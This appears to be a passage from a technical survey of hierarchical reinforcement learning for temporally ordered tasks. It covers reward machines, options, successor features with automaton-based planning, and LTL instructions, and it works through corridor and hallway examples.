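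In the five-cell corridor, suppose that each move costs 1, finishing the task earns 10 and there is no discounting. From cell 3, before the agent has visited A, the action values are:

| Move | "Go to A" | "A, then B" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 4 |
| Right | 6 | 2 |

The values for the sequence are lower by 4 for both moves, because the trip from A to B costs 4 however the agent got to A. Singh proved that this holds in general. If $T$ is the $l$-th elemental task in the composite task $C$, then while the agent is working on $T$,

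$$Q_C(x',a) = Q_T(x,a) + K(C,l)$$

where $x'$ is the state $x$ with the memory bits added. The constant $K$ doesn't depend on the state or the action, so the best move for the elemental task is also the best move for the sequence. An agent that knows the elemental tasks has to learn only one new number for each place in the sequence. The proof requires that there is no discounting, that costs are the same in every task, that rewards come only at final states, and that each elemental task has a single final state.

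Singh's agent also had to discover which elemental tasks made up each sequence. Several modules learned action values, and a gating module learned which of them to use at each point. In a simulation on an 8 by 8 grid, a robot learned to visit A, B and C and to carry out three sequences of these visits, with a reward only at the end of each sequence. With three modules for the six tasks, the robot at first did worse than one with a separate module for each task, but it learned all six rapidly once the gating module had learned which module to use. In another simulation, the robot learned to visit C and then trained on "B, then C". A newly added module learned to visit B, although the robot never trained on that task by itself.

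### One option per change of stage

A reward machine already divides a task into stages, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use to define sub-tasks. In their method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), the agent learns one option for each possible move between stages. For example, the task of bringing coffee and mail to the office has four stages before completion: the agent has neither, only the coffee, only the mail, or both. The agent learns five options for moving through these stages, such as "get the mail when you already have the coffee".

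The option that leads from stage $u$ to stage $v$ can start in any environment state while the task is in stage $u$. It stops when the stage changes or the episode ends. Its reward for each step is

$$r_{u,v}(s,a,s') = \delta_r(u)(s,a,s') + \begin{cases} r^+ & \text{if the next stage is } v \\ r^- & \text{if the next stage is neither } u \text{ nor } v \\ 0 & \text{if the stage stays } u \end{cases}$$

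The first term is the reward machine's own reward. The agent gets the bonus $r^+$ for reaching the intended stage and the penalty $r^-$ for reaching a different one. In the gridworld experiments, $r^+$ was 1 and $r^-$ was 0. The agent learns all the options at the same time because, as in CRM, it can compute the reward each step would have earned under every option.

The high-level policy chooses among the options that start in the current stage. It learns from the reward machine's rewards alone, without the bonuses and penalties. If an option runs for $k$ steps with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and ends in state $s'$ and stage $u'$, the agent moves its estimate for choosing that option towards

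$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{v'} Q(s',u',v')$$

This estimate depends on the agent's position as well as the stage, so the agent can learn to get the mail first when the mail is closer.

In the office, the Minecraft-like grid and Water World, HRM usually learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. Reward shaping, which had helped CRM in the gridworlds, made HRM worse there, and Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why. HRM also took the most computing time, because the agent updates one value for every option at each step.

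### The nearest coffee machine

HRM can learn a worse policy because each option changes the stage as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' office example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even though using another would make the whole trip shorter.

Suppose a hallway has eight squares in a row, numbered from west to east. Squares 1 and 6 have coffee machines, the office is in square 8, and the agent starts in square 3.

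| | West machine | East machine |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the coffee | 2 | 3 |
| Moves from there to the office | 7 | 2 |
| Total moves | 9 | 5 |
| Value of the option's bonus ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Value of the delivery ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The coffee option learns from the bonus, so it goes west. A larger bonus wouldn't change this, because the agent gets the same bonus at either machine. The high-level policy also can't correct the mistake, because "get coffee" is its only useful choice.

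Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes the kinds of optimality involved:

- **Global optimality:** no policy of any kind has a higher return.
- **Hierarchical optimality:** no policy that fits the given division into sub-tasks has a higher return.
- **Recursive optimality:** each sub-policy is the best one for its own sub-task, given the sub-policies it calls on.

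How far these differ depends on how the designer divides up the task. In the hallway, the best policies of each kind need the following numbers of moves:

| Sub-policies for getting coffee | Recursive | Hierarchical | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which may end at either machine | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| One, which has to end at the west machine | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Two, one for each machine | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With one sub-policy for each machine, the high-level policy can compare the two complete trips. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers overlooked the problem with recursive optimality because each of their sub-tasks, like Singh's, had a single final state.

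A designer can also correct the sub-policy by giving it a different reward for each place where it may end. In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors to reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the goal is 2 moves from one door and 6 from the other. If the designer adds end rewards of −2 and −6 for those doors, respectively, the best way out of the room is also the best way to the goal. In the hallway, the end rewards would be −7 for the west machine and −2 for the east one. The totals from square 3 would then be −9 for going west and −5 for going east, so the agent would go east.

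But these end rewards are right only for a delivery to the office. If the agent has to take the coffee to a desk in square 2, the end rewards become −1 and −4, and the west machine is the better choice. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn a sub-policy without knowing what comes next, which makes the sub-policy easier to reuse in other tasks.

Finding good end rewards is also difficult. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guessed rewards and corrects them after each solution. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole set of sub-tasks repeatedly, which can take as long as solving the original problem directly. Dietterich's experiments used a simpler rule, with an end reward of 0 for acceptable endings and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others.

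### One option per sub-goal

HRM's options belong to a particular reward machine. In *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021), the agent instead learns one option for each sub-goal, such as "reach the office", regardless of the stage of the task. The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always", and software translates it into a task automaton.

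The framework separates what the agent must achieve from what it must avoid. In one of Araki and colleagues' examples, a parent's sub-goals are to go shopping, collect a child and drive home, and a safety rule penalizes driving into a lake. The parent's partner may also phone to say that they will collect the child, an event that changes the task but is outside the agent's control.

Each option can start anywhere and ends only at its sub-goal. From its training, the agent knows the expected reward $R_p(s)$ for going from state $s$ to sub-goal $p$, including any safety costs. It then plans with a method called logical value iteration. Without discounting or outside events, and with equal weight on every stage, the calculation is

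$$Q(f,s,p) = R_p(s) + V(f',s_p), \qquad V(f,s) = \max_p Q(f,s,p)$$

where $f$ is the current stage, $s_p$ is the state at sub-goal $p$, and $f'$ is the stage after the agent reaches it. The general version also includes discounting and the probabilities of outside events.

In the hallway, the agent has one option for each machine and one for the office. Once it has coffee, $V$ is −7 at the west machine and −2 at the east one. From the start, going to the west machine is therefore worth $-2-7=-9$ and going to the east one $-3-2=-5$, so the agent goes east. If the instruction changes to "go to the office, then get coffee", only the automaton changes. The agent plans again with the same options, a kind of reuse that successor features learned for one reward machine did not allow. The new trip takes seven moves, five to the office and two back to the east machine.

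Araki and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task and has the same expected return as the best policy over basic actions. They assume that:

- each sub-goal is a single state
- the agent can complete the task from any stage by reaching sub-goals alone
- every step has a finite cost
- an episode ends only when the agent reaches its goal, so that never finishing is infinitely costly
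- the agent knows from the start which outside events will occur.

The theorem needs a further condition if moves have random outcomes. Suppose the agent's first move puts it next to one of the two machines at random. If it has committed to the east machine, it has to cross the hallway half the time. An agent that could choose again would use whichever machine was beside it. The best policy over basic actions would do the same, so it beats the best sequence of complete options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the loss from committing to a sub-task from the loss in learning the policies themselves. In their experiments, changing when the agent could switch and changing what it learned from gave complementary gains. But being able to switch wouldn't help an agent whose only coffee option leads to the wrong machine.

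Safety rules also limit reuse. Because the options include the penalties for breaking these rules, the agent has to retrain them if a rule changes. In the basic version, a rule can't change when the agent reaches a sub-goal, so "stay out of the office until you have coffee" requires an extension that trains the options for each state of the rule. The penalty for breaking a rule is finite and the penalty for never finishing is infinite, so the agent will break a rule if there is no other way to complete the task. A designer who would rather have the agent fail than break a rule can end the episode at the first violation.

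Araki and colleagues tested the framework on a delivery gridworld, a two-jointed robot arm that had to reach coloured balls, and a simulated arm that packed food into a lunchbox. Each environment had four tasks. One was a fixed sequence of four sub-goals, and another was "a or b, then c", like the choice of coffee machines. They compared several ways of adapting trained options to a new task:

| Method for choosing options | Retraining steps for a new task | Result |
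|---|---|---|
| Logical value iteration | About 10–50 | Optimal or close to it |
| Q-learning over the options | About 50–250 | Optimal or close to it |
| Always taking the cheapest next sub-goal | 0 | Worse on tasks with a choice of sub-goals |

Each step of logical value iteration is a round of calculation that requires no new experience in the environment. Learning the original options took tens of thousands of steps.

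The framework also learned its first tasks much faster than QRM, about ten times faster on the robot arms. But QRM received a reward only for completing the whole task, while each option received feedback on its own sub-goal. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that QRM would probably have learned as efficiently if it had been rewarded for each change of stage, though such rewards could make it choose a longer route through the automaton.

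QRM eventually did better than the options on the arm that reached for balls. Each ball was a small region instead of a single state, and the arm could pass through it at different speeds. A policy trained on the whole task can swing through one ball towards the next, which an option trained on one ball is not trained to do. The robot evidence is limited, since Araki and colleagues trained only one policy per task for each method and tested each lunchbox policy on just two runs.

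### Options that look ahead

A sub-goal with a single location can still correspond to more than one state. *Generalization of Temporal Logic Tasks via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a robot that has to visit a red ball and then a blue one. The robot starts in a room with a key. The red ball is in the next room, and the blue ball is behind a locked door. An option for reaching the red ball leaves the key behind, so the robot has to go back for it. The red ball is in one place, but arriving with the key and arriving without it are different states. If the number of moves is limited, the detour can make the task impossible. In the hallway, an agent with only eight moves would fail if it went to the west machine.

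Xu and Fekri therefore give each option the list $\xi$ of sub-goals that come after its own sub-goal $g$. When the agent learns from a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, its target is

$$\begin{cases} r + \gamma V(s';\xi) & \text{if the step reaches } g \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a';\xi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V(s';\xi)$ is the agent's estimate of the return from completing the remaining sub-goals, starting from $s'$. It has the same role as Dietterich's end rewards, but the agent learns it. Arriving at the red ball with the key now has a higher value than arriving without it, so the option picks up the key first.

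To learn $V$, the agent uses the larger of the return it received and an estimate that combines the rewards up to the next sub-goal with its current value for the rest. This spreads rare rewards faster but will tend to overestimate values when outcomes are random.

For a new task, the agent lists every sequence of sub-goals that would complete it. For example, the task "a, then b or c, then d or e" has four such sequences. The agent picks the one with the highest $V$, runs its first option and then chooses again for the rest of the task. The list can get long, since eight sub-goals in any order give 40,320 sequences. Looking ahead also gives the agent more to learn. With five sub-goals, there are only five ordinary options, but up to 125 combinations of a sub-goal and the next two. A neural network can generalise across these combinations, but the agent still has to train on enough of them.

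Xu and Fekri tested their method on a grid of letters, a grid of rooms with locks and keys, and a simulated robot that moved among coloured circles. The layouts were random, and the test tasks came from a set of more than a million. Their agent trained only on sequences of sub-goals, with no further training for the test tasks. An agent with ordinary options learned quickly at first but ended with the lowest returns. Xu and Fekri's agent also learned faster than two agents whose policies took the whole instruction as input.

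*T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) passes values between sub-policies without listing future sequences. It groups the automaton's transitions by the event they require, so every transition that requires touching a red ball belongs to the same sub-task. In one Water World task with eight colours, the automaton has 26 stages and 106 transitions, but this grouping gives at most 16 sub-tasks, one for the presence of each colour and one for its absence.

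The agent learns the sub-tasks in parallel, each with its own networks, and uses a high-level table to estimate which one to run in each stage. When a step completes a sub-task, the agent looks up the best next sub-task in this table and adds that sub-task's estimated value to the learning target. This gives the finished sub-policy credit for leaving the agent in a good position. Miao and colleagues also trained the agent without adding this value, and it performed worse on all eight test tasks.

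They compared the full method with six others, with ten runs on each task. The table gives the success rates on the two tasks in each environment for their method, QRM, HRM and a modular method that trains a separate learner for each stage:

| Environment | T4NMTD | Modular | QRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Cheetah-like robot | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
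| Race car | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 16%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
| Frozen Lake | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 0% |

The comparison may understate what HRM can do. For fairness, Miao and colleagues gave all the methods the same kind of reward shaping, but Toro Icarte and colleagues had found that their own form of shaping usually made HRM worse. HRM had also worked well on the cheetah-like robot in the earlier experiments, though with different tasks.

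Miao and colleagues' agent can reuse its sub-policies, but it needs more training for each new task. Its networks take the automaton's stage as an input, and the values they learn depend on what comes next in the automaton. On a new task in the same environment, the agent kept its networks, relearned the high-level table, and reached reliable success more than 2.67 times as fast as an agent that started from scratch.

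## How can stored policies be combined optimally for a new ordered task?

An agent can combine its stored policies optimally by first calculating the value of ending each sub-task in each possible place. It then uses these values as weights on its successor features, with a separate weight vector for each stage of the task. Kuric and colleagues call this method SF-FSA-VI, after successor features, finite state automata and value iteration. If the same events have to happen in a new order, the agent only has to plan again.

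### Exit states as features

The method needs a list of exit states, the environment states in which a relevant event happens. During training, an episode ends as soon as the agent enters one of them. The feature vector has one number per exit state, which is 1 on the move that enters that state and 0 otherwise. A policy's successor features predict where its episode will end, with later endings discounted. In the five-cell corridor, where A and B are the exit states, a policy that heads for A from cell 3 has successor features (0.9, 0), because it enters A on its second move.

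A weight vector assigns each exit state a reward for ending there, which is Dietterich's end reward. The right end rewards depend on what comes next, so Dean and Lin's method had to solve the sub-tasks repeatedly. Kuric and colleagues avoid this by learning a convex coverage set (CCS) once, using the 2022 method of Alegre and colleagues. The set contains an optimal policy for every choice of end rewards, so the agent can change the end rewards without further learning.

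Some training episodes must also start in each exit state, because the next sub-task will begin there. The guarantee for a CCS covers only the average return over the starting states. If every exit state is a possible start, a policy that is suboptimal from any one of them has a lower average, so a policy with an optimal average must be optimal from all of them.

### One weight vector per stage

The task automaton gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that. Let $\varepsilon_j$ be an exit state, and let $u_j$ be the stage that follows when the agent reaches it during stage $u$. If the event there is irrelevant in stage $u$, then $u_j$ is just $u$ again. The weight $w_j(u)$ is the value of arriving at $\varepsilon_j$ during stage $u$. It is 1 if the arrival completes the task. Otherwise it is the value of the best way to continue from there:

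$$w_j^{k+1}(u) = \max_{a,\,\pi}\; \psi^{\pi}(\varepsilon_j,a)\cdot w^{k}(u_j)$$

The agent starts with all weights at 0 and repeats this update for every stage and exit state until the weights settle. The maximum runs over the first action and the stored policies, so each update only multiplies stored forecasts by the current weights. The agent then acts by generalized policy improvement (GPI) with the weights of its current stage:

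$$\mu(u,s) \in \arg\max_a \max_\pi\; \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w(u)$$

The option keyboard also changes its weights during a task, but it has to learn which weights to use by trial and error. Here the agent calculates them from the automaton.

### The corridor with calculated weights

For "first A, then B", the agent needs only two stored policies, "head for A" and "head for B". From A, it takes four moves to reach B, so the forecast for B is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Stepping out of A and back in takes two moves, which gives a forecast of 0.9 for A. The forecasts from B are the mirror image. The weights on (A, B) then develop as follows:

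| Round | Before A | After A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.729, 0) | (0.729, 1) |
| 3 | (0.729, 0.531) | (0.729, 1) |

In round 1, only the arrival that completes the task, at B after A, has any value. In round 2, arriving at A gets the value of the trip from there to B. In round 3, arriving at B before A also gets a value, because the agent can still go to A and come back, which is worth $0.729 \times 0.729 = 0.531$. The values don't change in later rounds.

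With these weights, GPI gives the following values for the two moves in cell 3:

| Stage | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A | 0.656 | 0.531 | left |
| After A | 0.729 | 0.900 | right |

The agent now makes different moves in the same cell, which no fixed weighting could achieve. It also doesn't get stuck at A, because in cell 2 after visiting A, carrying on towards B is worth 0.81 and going back is worth 0.729.

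The weight on B is positive even before the agent reaches A. With fixed weights, a positive weight on B rewarded the wrong order. In this method, the weight is only an estimate of the reward the agent can still earn after reaching B too early, not a reward it collects at B. The agent earns that reward only by completing the task in the right order.

For "first B, then A", the weights become (0.531, 0.729) before B and (1, 0.729) after it, while the two policies and their successor features stay the same. Successor features learned for one reward machine could not be reused this way, because they predict events in particular stages of that machine.

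The published update leaves out one step of discounting at each exit state. In cell 3 before A, it gives going left a value of $0.9^4 = 0.656$. But the reward comes on the sixth move, so the return is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, as it was in the product MDP. The values differ because the successor features don't discount an episode's first move. When one sub-task follows another, the first move of the new sub-task comes one step after the arrival, so the value of continuing needs another factor of $\gamma$. Multiplying the right-hand side of the update by $\gamma$ corrects this. The weights become (0.656, 0.430) before A and (0.656, 1) after it, and the agent makes the same moves.

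On other maps the missing factor could change which route the agent takes, because the published update leaves out one step of discounting for every exit state on a route. It would value a six-move route through two other exit states at $0.9^3$ and a five-move route through none at $0.9^4$, so the agent would take the longer one. With the correction, the method gives the right answer in the hallway with two coffee machines. Arriving without coffee is worth 0.48 at the west machine and 0.81 at the east machine. From the starting square, going west is therefore worth 0.43 and going east 0.66, which are the values of the two complete trips.

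### Why the weights lead to an optimal policy

The proof first shows that the weights converge. Suppose two sets of weights differ by at most $\delta$ in every entry. Each new weight is the largest of several weighted sums of old weights, where the coefficients in each sum are a policy's forecasts from an exit state. These coefficients are nonnegative, and they add up to at most $\gamma$ if the agent always needs at least two moves to get from one exit state to the next. After one round, the two sets therefore differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same final weights from any starting point. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 20 rounds reduce the largest possible error to 12% of its initial value.

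Kuric and colleagues assume only that each sub-task takes at least one step. But if two exit states are neighbours, their formula doesn't discount a single step between them, and the coefficients could add up to 1. The extra factor of $\gamma$ also solves this problem.

The second part of the proof concerns the final weights. GPI over the CCS is optimal for any end rewards, and the final end rewards equal the values of continuing optimally. These two conditions are the optimality equations of the product MDP, written only for the exit states. The agent solves them for one number per exit state and stage, then computes the values of all other states from the stored forecasts.

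With the same two policies, every entry in the GPI table for cell 3 was 0 in the product MDP. Now the weight on A includes the value of going to B afterward, so GPI can choose the first half of the plan without a stored policy for the whole plan.

### The Delivery and Office experiments

Kuric and colleagues tested the method on two grids. In Delivery, which comes from Araki and colleagues' work on logical options, each of four events happens in a single cell. The grid also has obstacles, and entering one sets all four features to −1,000. In their version of Office, coffee, mail and an office are each available in two places, so there are six exit states for three events. They used three kinds of task, which in Office were:

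- **Sequential:** get coffee, then mail, then go to an office.
- **Disjunction:** get coffee or mail, then go to an office.
- **Composite:** get coffee and mail in either order, then go to an office.

The agent never trained on these tasks. It trained each stored policy for 8,000 steps, and Kuric and colleagues regularly paused training to plan for every task with the policies learned so far. They compared it with the Logical Options Framework (LOF) and with Q-learning on the product MDP. Each step scored −1, and they averaged the total scores over the three tasks, with five random seeds per task.

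SF-FSA-VI reached optimal performance first on both grids. It did very badly at the start in Delivery because it learns its policies one after another, and the first few could not complete the tasks. LOF updates all its options on every step and reached optimal performance in Delivery only slightly later than SF-FSA-VI. Q-learning was the slowest on both grids.

In Office, LOF took a longer route than necessary on the composite task. Kuric and colleagues attribute this to each event having two locations, since LOF's guarantee assumes one state per sub-goal. However, they also count one LOF option per exit state. In the hallway, separate options for the two coffee machines were enough to find the shortest trip, and the same should hold in any grid without random moves. LOF may therefore have failed because the planner treated both locations as the same sub-goal. If so, a different choice of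 options would have fixed the problem.

The other comparison concerned the cost of planning once all the policies had been learned. In each round and for each stage, SF-FSA-VI goes through every pair of an exit state and a stored policy, while LOF goes through every pair of an environment state and an option:

| | Delivery | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | 225 | 121 |
| Exit states | 4 | 6 |
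| Policies in the CCS | 15 | 12 |
| Pairs per stage and round, SF-FSA-VI | 60 | 72 |
| Pairs per stage and round, LOF | 900 | 726 |

SF-FSA-VI also needed fewer rounds, but part of this advantage comes from how LOF was run. When each option ends in a single state, LOF's planning formula uses the values of later stages only at the sub-goals. A version that calculated only those values would have 16 pairs in Delivery and 36 in Office, fewer than SF-FSA-VI has.

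### Committing late

Delivery has four exit states, but its CCS contains 15 policies. In a deterministic environment, four policies are enough, one for each exit state. Each route then ends in a known exit state after a known number of moves, so the best plan is always a shortest route to one of them. GPI can find it by comparing the four policies in every state. The CCS is larger because it contains the policies with the best average over all starting states, including policies that go to A from some cells and to B from others. GPI could have built these from the four. As Kuric and colleagues note, the full set may therefore be unnecessary when the environment is deterministic.

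Random outcomes change this. Suppose an agent has to reach either a blue or a red exit. It can reach blue in four moves by going up, or red in four moves by going down. If it goes straight ahead instead, the wind puts it one move from blue or one move from red, with equal probability, and seven moves from the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a weight of 1 on each exit, the plans compare as follows:

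| Plan | Forecast (blue, red) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then on to blue | (0.729, 0) | 0.729 |
| Ahead, then to blue in any case | (0.689, 0) | 0.689 |
| Ahead, then to whichever exit is nearer | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.90 |

The last plan is the best, but a library with one policy per exit does not contain it. GPI over that library could switch policies after the wind has blown, but it values the first move as if the agent then followed a single stored policy. This gives going ahead a value of only 0.689, so the agent goes up (or down, which is equally good). A CCS contains the flexible policy because that policy is optimal for some weights. It also contains a policy that commits immediately, which is best when the less valuable exit is worth under about 62% of the other.

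The Double Slit experiment tests this on a larger scale. The agent starts in the middle row at the left edge of a grid and has to reach either a blue or a red exit. Each step pushes it one column to the right, and it can also move up, down or one more column to the right. Wind can shift it up or down by as many as three cells at every step. Moving right brings the agent closer to both exits, so it should delay choosing between them for as long as possible. SF-FSA-VI scored −19.7 on average and LOF −22.7. Each step scores −1, so SF-FSA-VI took about three fewer steps on average. The scores varied a lot, by ±3.65 for SF-FSA-VI and ±5.72 for LOF.

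The agent also plans to maximise a discounted reward of 1 at the end, whereas the score counts steps. These objectives agree when nothing is random, but discounting favours gambles. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an even chance of finishing in 5 or 16 steps has a value of about 0.43, compared with 0.39 for finishing in exactly 10, although the gamble takes 10.5 steps on average. The optimality proof therefore doesn't guarantee the best possible score in the Double Slit.

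In one class of problems, one solution per exit state is enough even when transitions are random. *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez, 2022) studies environments where the agent can change the probabilities of the next state but receives a larger penalty the further it moves them from their defaults. A change of variables makes the equation for the optimal values linear, so the agent can solve for any rewards at the exit states by adding up the solutions for single exit states.

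Infante and colleagues divide the environment into regions, such as rooms, and define sub-tasks for moving between them. The agent can learn a globally optimal policy by computing the values of the states on the boundaries and deriving its policy from them. Regions that work in the same way can share sub-tasks. When boundary states were only a small part of the environment, the method needed much less experience than an agent without this division. SF-FSA-VI extends the idea to ordinary MDPs, where solutions can't be combined by adding them as they can in Infante and colleagues' setting, so it needs the larger set of policies.

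### What the agent has to know in advance

The guarantee covers any task automaton whose events happen in the known exit states. If a new exit state is added, such as a third coffee machine in the office, the feature vector gets longer and the agent has to extend its CCS. Kuric and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which event belongs to which exit state, that events happen nowhere else, and that no two happen at once. A designer can get around the last condition by treating "coffee and mail together" as a single event.

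An exit state must also describe everything that matters for the rest of the task. In Xu and Fekri's locked-door example, reaching the red ball with the key and reaching it without the key would be separate exit states. Objects that disappear add many more exit states. With five boxes to collect, each box can be picked up while any combination of the other four remains, which gives $5 \times 16 = 80$ exit states and as many features.

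That would be a serious problem, since the size of a CCS often grows exponentially with the number of features. Kuric and colleagues acknowledge that learning the full set could take too much computation when there are many exit states. They suggest learning only part of it, which causes a limited loss in performance, or dividing the environment into smaller parts with fewer exits each. Alegre and colleagues' Option Keyboard Basis might be another solution, because it can reproduce every policy in a CCS from a smaller library. The planner would then need successor features for the policies the keyboard produces as well as for the stored ones.

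Prohibitions that depend on the stage fit into this method more easily than into LOF. For "ask before you delete", deleting without asking can lead to a dead-end stage from which the task can't be completed. All the weights in that stage stay at 0, so the weight on deleting is also 0 until the agent has asked. Once it has asked, the agent can use the same stored policy to delete the file.

This works only while the agent can still complete the task. If there is nobody to ask, every option is worth 0, and the weights don't stop the agent from deleting the file anyway. A designer could give the dead end a negative value, but the original guarantee for a CCS covers only non-negative weights, so the agent might lack the policies it needs to avoid an exit.

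### Continuous states and imperfect forecasts

Both test grids are small enough for the agent to keep a table of forecasts. Kuric and colleagues expect the method to work in continuous environments with minor changes, such as using a region instead of a single exit state and adding reward shaping, but they did not test this. A region creates a problem for the proof because the method gives each exit a single weight, while the value of entering a region can depend on where the agent enters it and how fast it is moving. This difficulty arose when Araki and colleagues' robot arm reached for balls.

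The agent would need a more detailed forecast of how it will arrive in an exit region, which the successor measure described by Di Ventura and colleagues might provide. This measure predicts how much discounted time a policy will spend in any set of states, and it is also defined for continuous spaces. A planner could use it to divide an exit region into small pieces and weight each one separately, but this would again increase the number of weights.

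Neural networks would also make the forecasts inexact. If the estimated values of continuing from an exit state are off by at most $\epsilon$, then by a standard contraction argument the final weights are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Errors can build up because each stage's weights depend on the next stage's. The agent then chooses its moves using both inexact weights and inexact successor features, which can reduce its return further.

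The forecasts can also become outdated because the environment itself has changed. In the Double Slit, for example, a stronger wind would make all the stored successor features wrong. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend successor features to such changes. They write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features, just as ordinary successor features do with the reward. The value of an action is then

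$$p^{\top}\,\tau(s,a)\,w$$

where $w$ holds the weights for the reward, $p$ the weights for the dynamics, and $\tau$ is a table of forecasts learned for one stored policy under one set of dynamics. When the wind changes, the agent can put in a new $p$ without relearning $\tau$. The result is exact only for the first move, because the forecasts of everything after it still assume the old dynamics.

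Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss, with one term proportional to $\kappa$, the largest difference between the new dynamics and those of any stored policy, on a scale from 0 to 2. All the stored dynamics have to be close to the new ones, because any stored policy can determine the action that GPI chooses. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this term is 1,800 times $\kappa$ times the largest possible reward for one step. A difference of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of 18 such rewards, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if the dynamics hardly change.

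Nikulski and colleagues' experiment went better than the bound would suggest. Their agent moved on a 3 by 4 grid, where it sometimes slipped sideways and received a small penalty for every step. They trained it on four combinations of slip probability and step penalty, then tested it on 620 combinations, giving it the correct weights each time. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features trained on the same four combinations. Their tasks had ordinary Markov rewards without an automaton, and they leave continuous tasks to future work.

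## How are new temporal-logic instructions followed without retraining?

An agent can follow a new instruction without retraining if it has already learned the kinds of step the instruction contains. As in the Logical Options Framework, software translates a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) into a task automaton. The agent then chooses a path through the automaton and carries out each step. Kuric and colleagues' planner does this optimally, but the agent needs a list of every exit state. Other methods also work when objects are in different places in every episode or the agent has only sensor readings, but they don't guarantee the best route.

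### Instructions as formulas

An LTL formula describes a sequence of time steps. It combines events that are true or false at each step, such as "at A", using "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and operators for time. $F\varphi$ means $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step, $G\varphi$ means it is true at every step from now on, and $X\varphi$ means it is true at the next step. The formula $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ means $\psi$ becomes true at some step and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.

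| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit A, then B | $F(A \wedge F B)$ |
| Stay away from B until you have reached A | $\neg B\;U\;A$ |
| Never touch C | $G\,\neg C$ |
| Visit A or B | $F A \vee F B$ |
| Keep visiting both A and B forever | $G F A \wedge G F B$ |
| Eventually reach A and stay there | $F G A$ |

Small differences in wording can change what the agent is allowed or required to do. The first formula allows the agent to visit B before A, as long as it visits B again after A. "Ask before you delete" is close to $\neg\text{delete}\;U\;\text{ask}$, but that formula also requires the agent to ask at some point, even if it never deletes anything. Adding $\vee\; G\,\neg\text{delete}$ removes this requirement.

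Standard LTL describes runs that never end. A variant for finite runs evaluates the same formulas up to the last step, so $G\,\neg C$ means that the agent doesn't touch C during the run. This variant suits tasks that can be finished but not endless ones, because in a finite run $G F A$ is true whenever the agent is at A on the last step, however rarely it was there before.

### From the formula to the automaton

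One way to build the automaton is to rewrite the formula after every step so that it describes only what remains to be done. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) uses this procedure, called LTL progression. Progression splits each operator into a part about the current step and a part about the future. $F\varphi$ becomes "whatever remains of $\varphi$, or $F\varphi$", and $G\varphi$ becomes "whatever remains of $\varphi$, and $G\varphi$".

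"Eventually A, and after that B, never touching C" is $F(A \wedge F B) \wedge G\,\neg C$. Suppose the agent reaches A without touching B or C. The part about A is now true, which leaves $F B$. The rule for $F$ also keeps the original $F(A \wedge F B)$ as an alternative, so the remainder is $F B \vee F(A \wedge F B)$. Any run that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so this simplifies to $F B$. Doing the same for every event gives the whole automaton:

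| Stage (what remains) | Event | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $F(A \wedge F B) \wedge G\,\neg C$ | A | 2 |
| 1 | B, or nothing | 1 |
| 2: $F B \wedge G\,\neg C$ | B | 3 |
| 2 | A, or nothing | 2 |
| 3: $G\,\neg C$ | A, B, or nothing | 3 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | C | Failed |

The table assumes that A, B and C are different places. If A and B could be true at once, a single step could take the agent from stage 1 to stage 3. The designer can rule this out by writing $F(A \wedge X F B)$.

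If A is coffee, B is the office and C is the decorations, this is nearly the reward machine for the office. They differ at stage 3, where the reward machine ended the task at the delivery, but under standard LTL the agent can still fail by breaking a decoration later. Vaezipoor and colleagues reward the agent with 1 when the remaining formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", so an agent with this formula could never earn the 1. A designer can use finite runs instead, or write $\neg C\;U\;(A \wedge (\neg C\;U\;B))$, which becomes true as soon as the agent reaches B.

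Endless tasks need a different rule for success. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting stage infinitely often. For $G F A \wedge G F B$, which requires A and B to each occur infinitely often, the automaton can advance when A occurs, enter an accepting stage when B next occurs, and then start again. An agent fails if it ever stops repeating this cycle, no matter how many times it has completed it.

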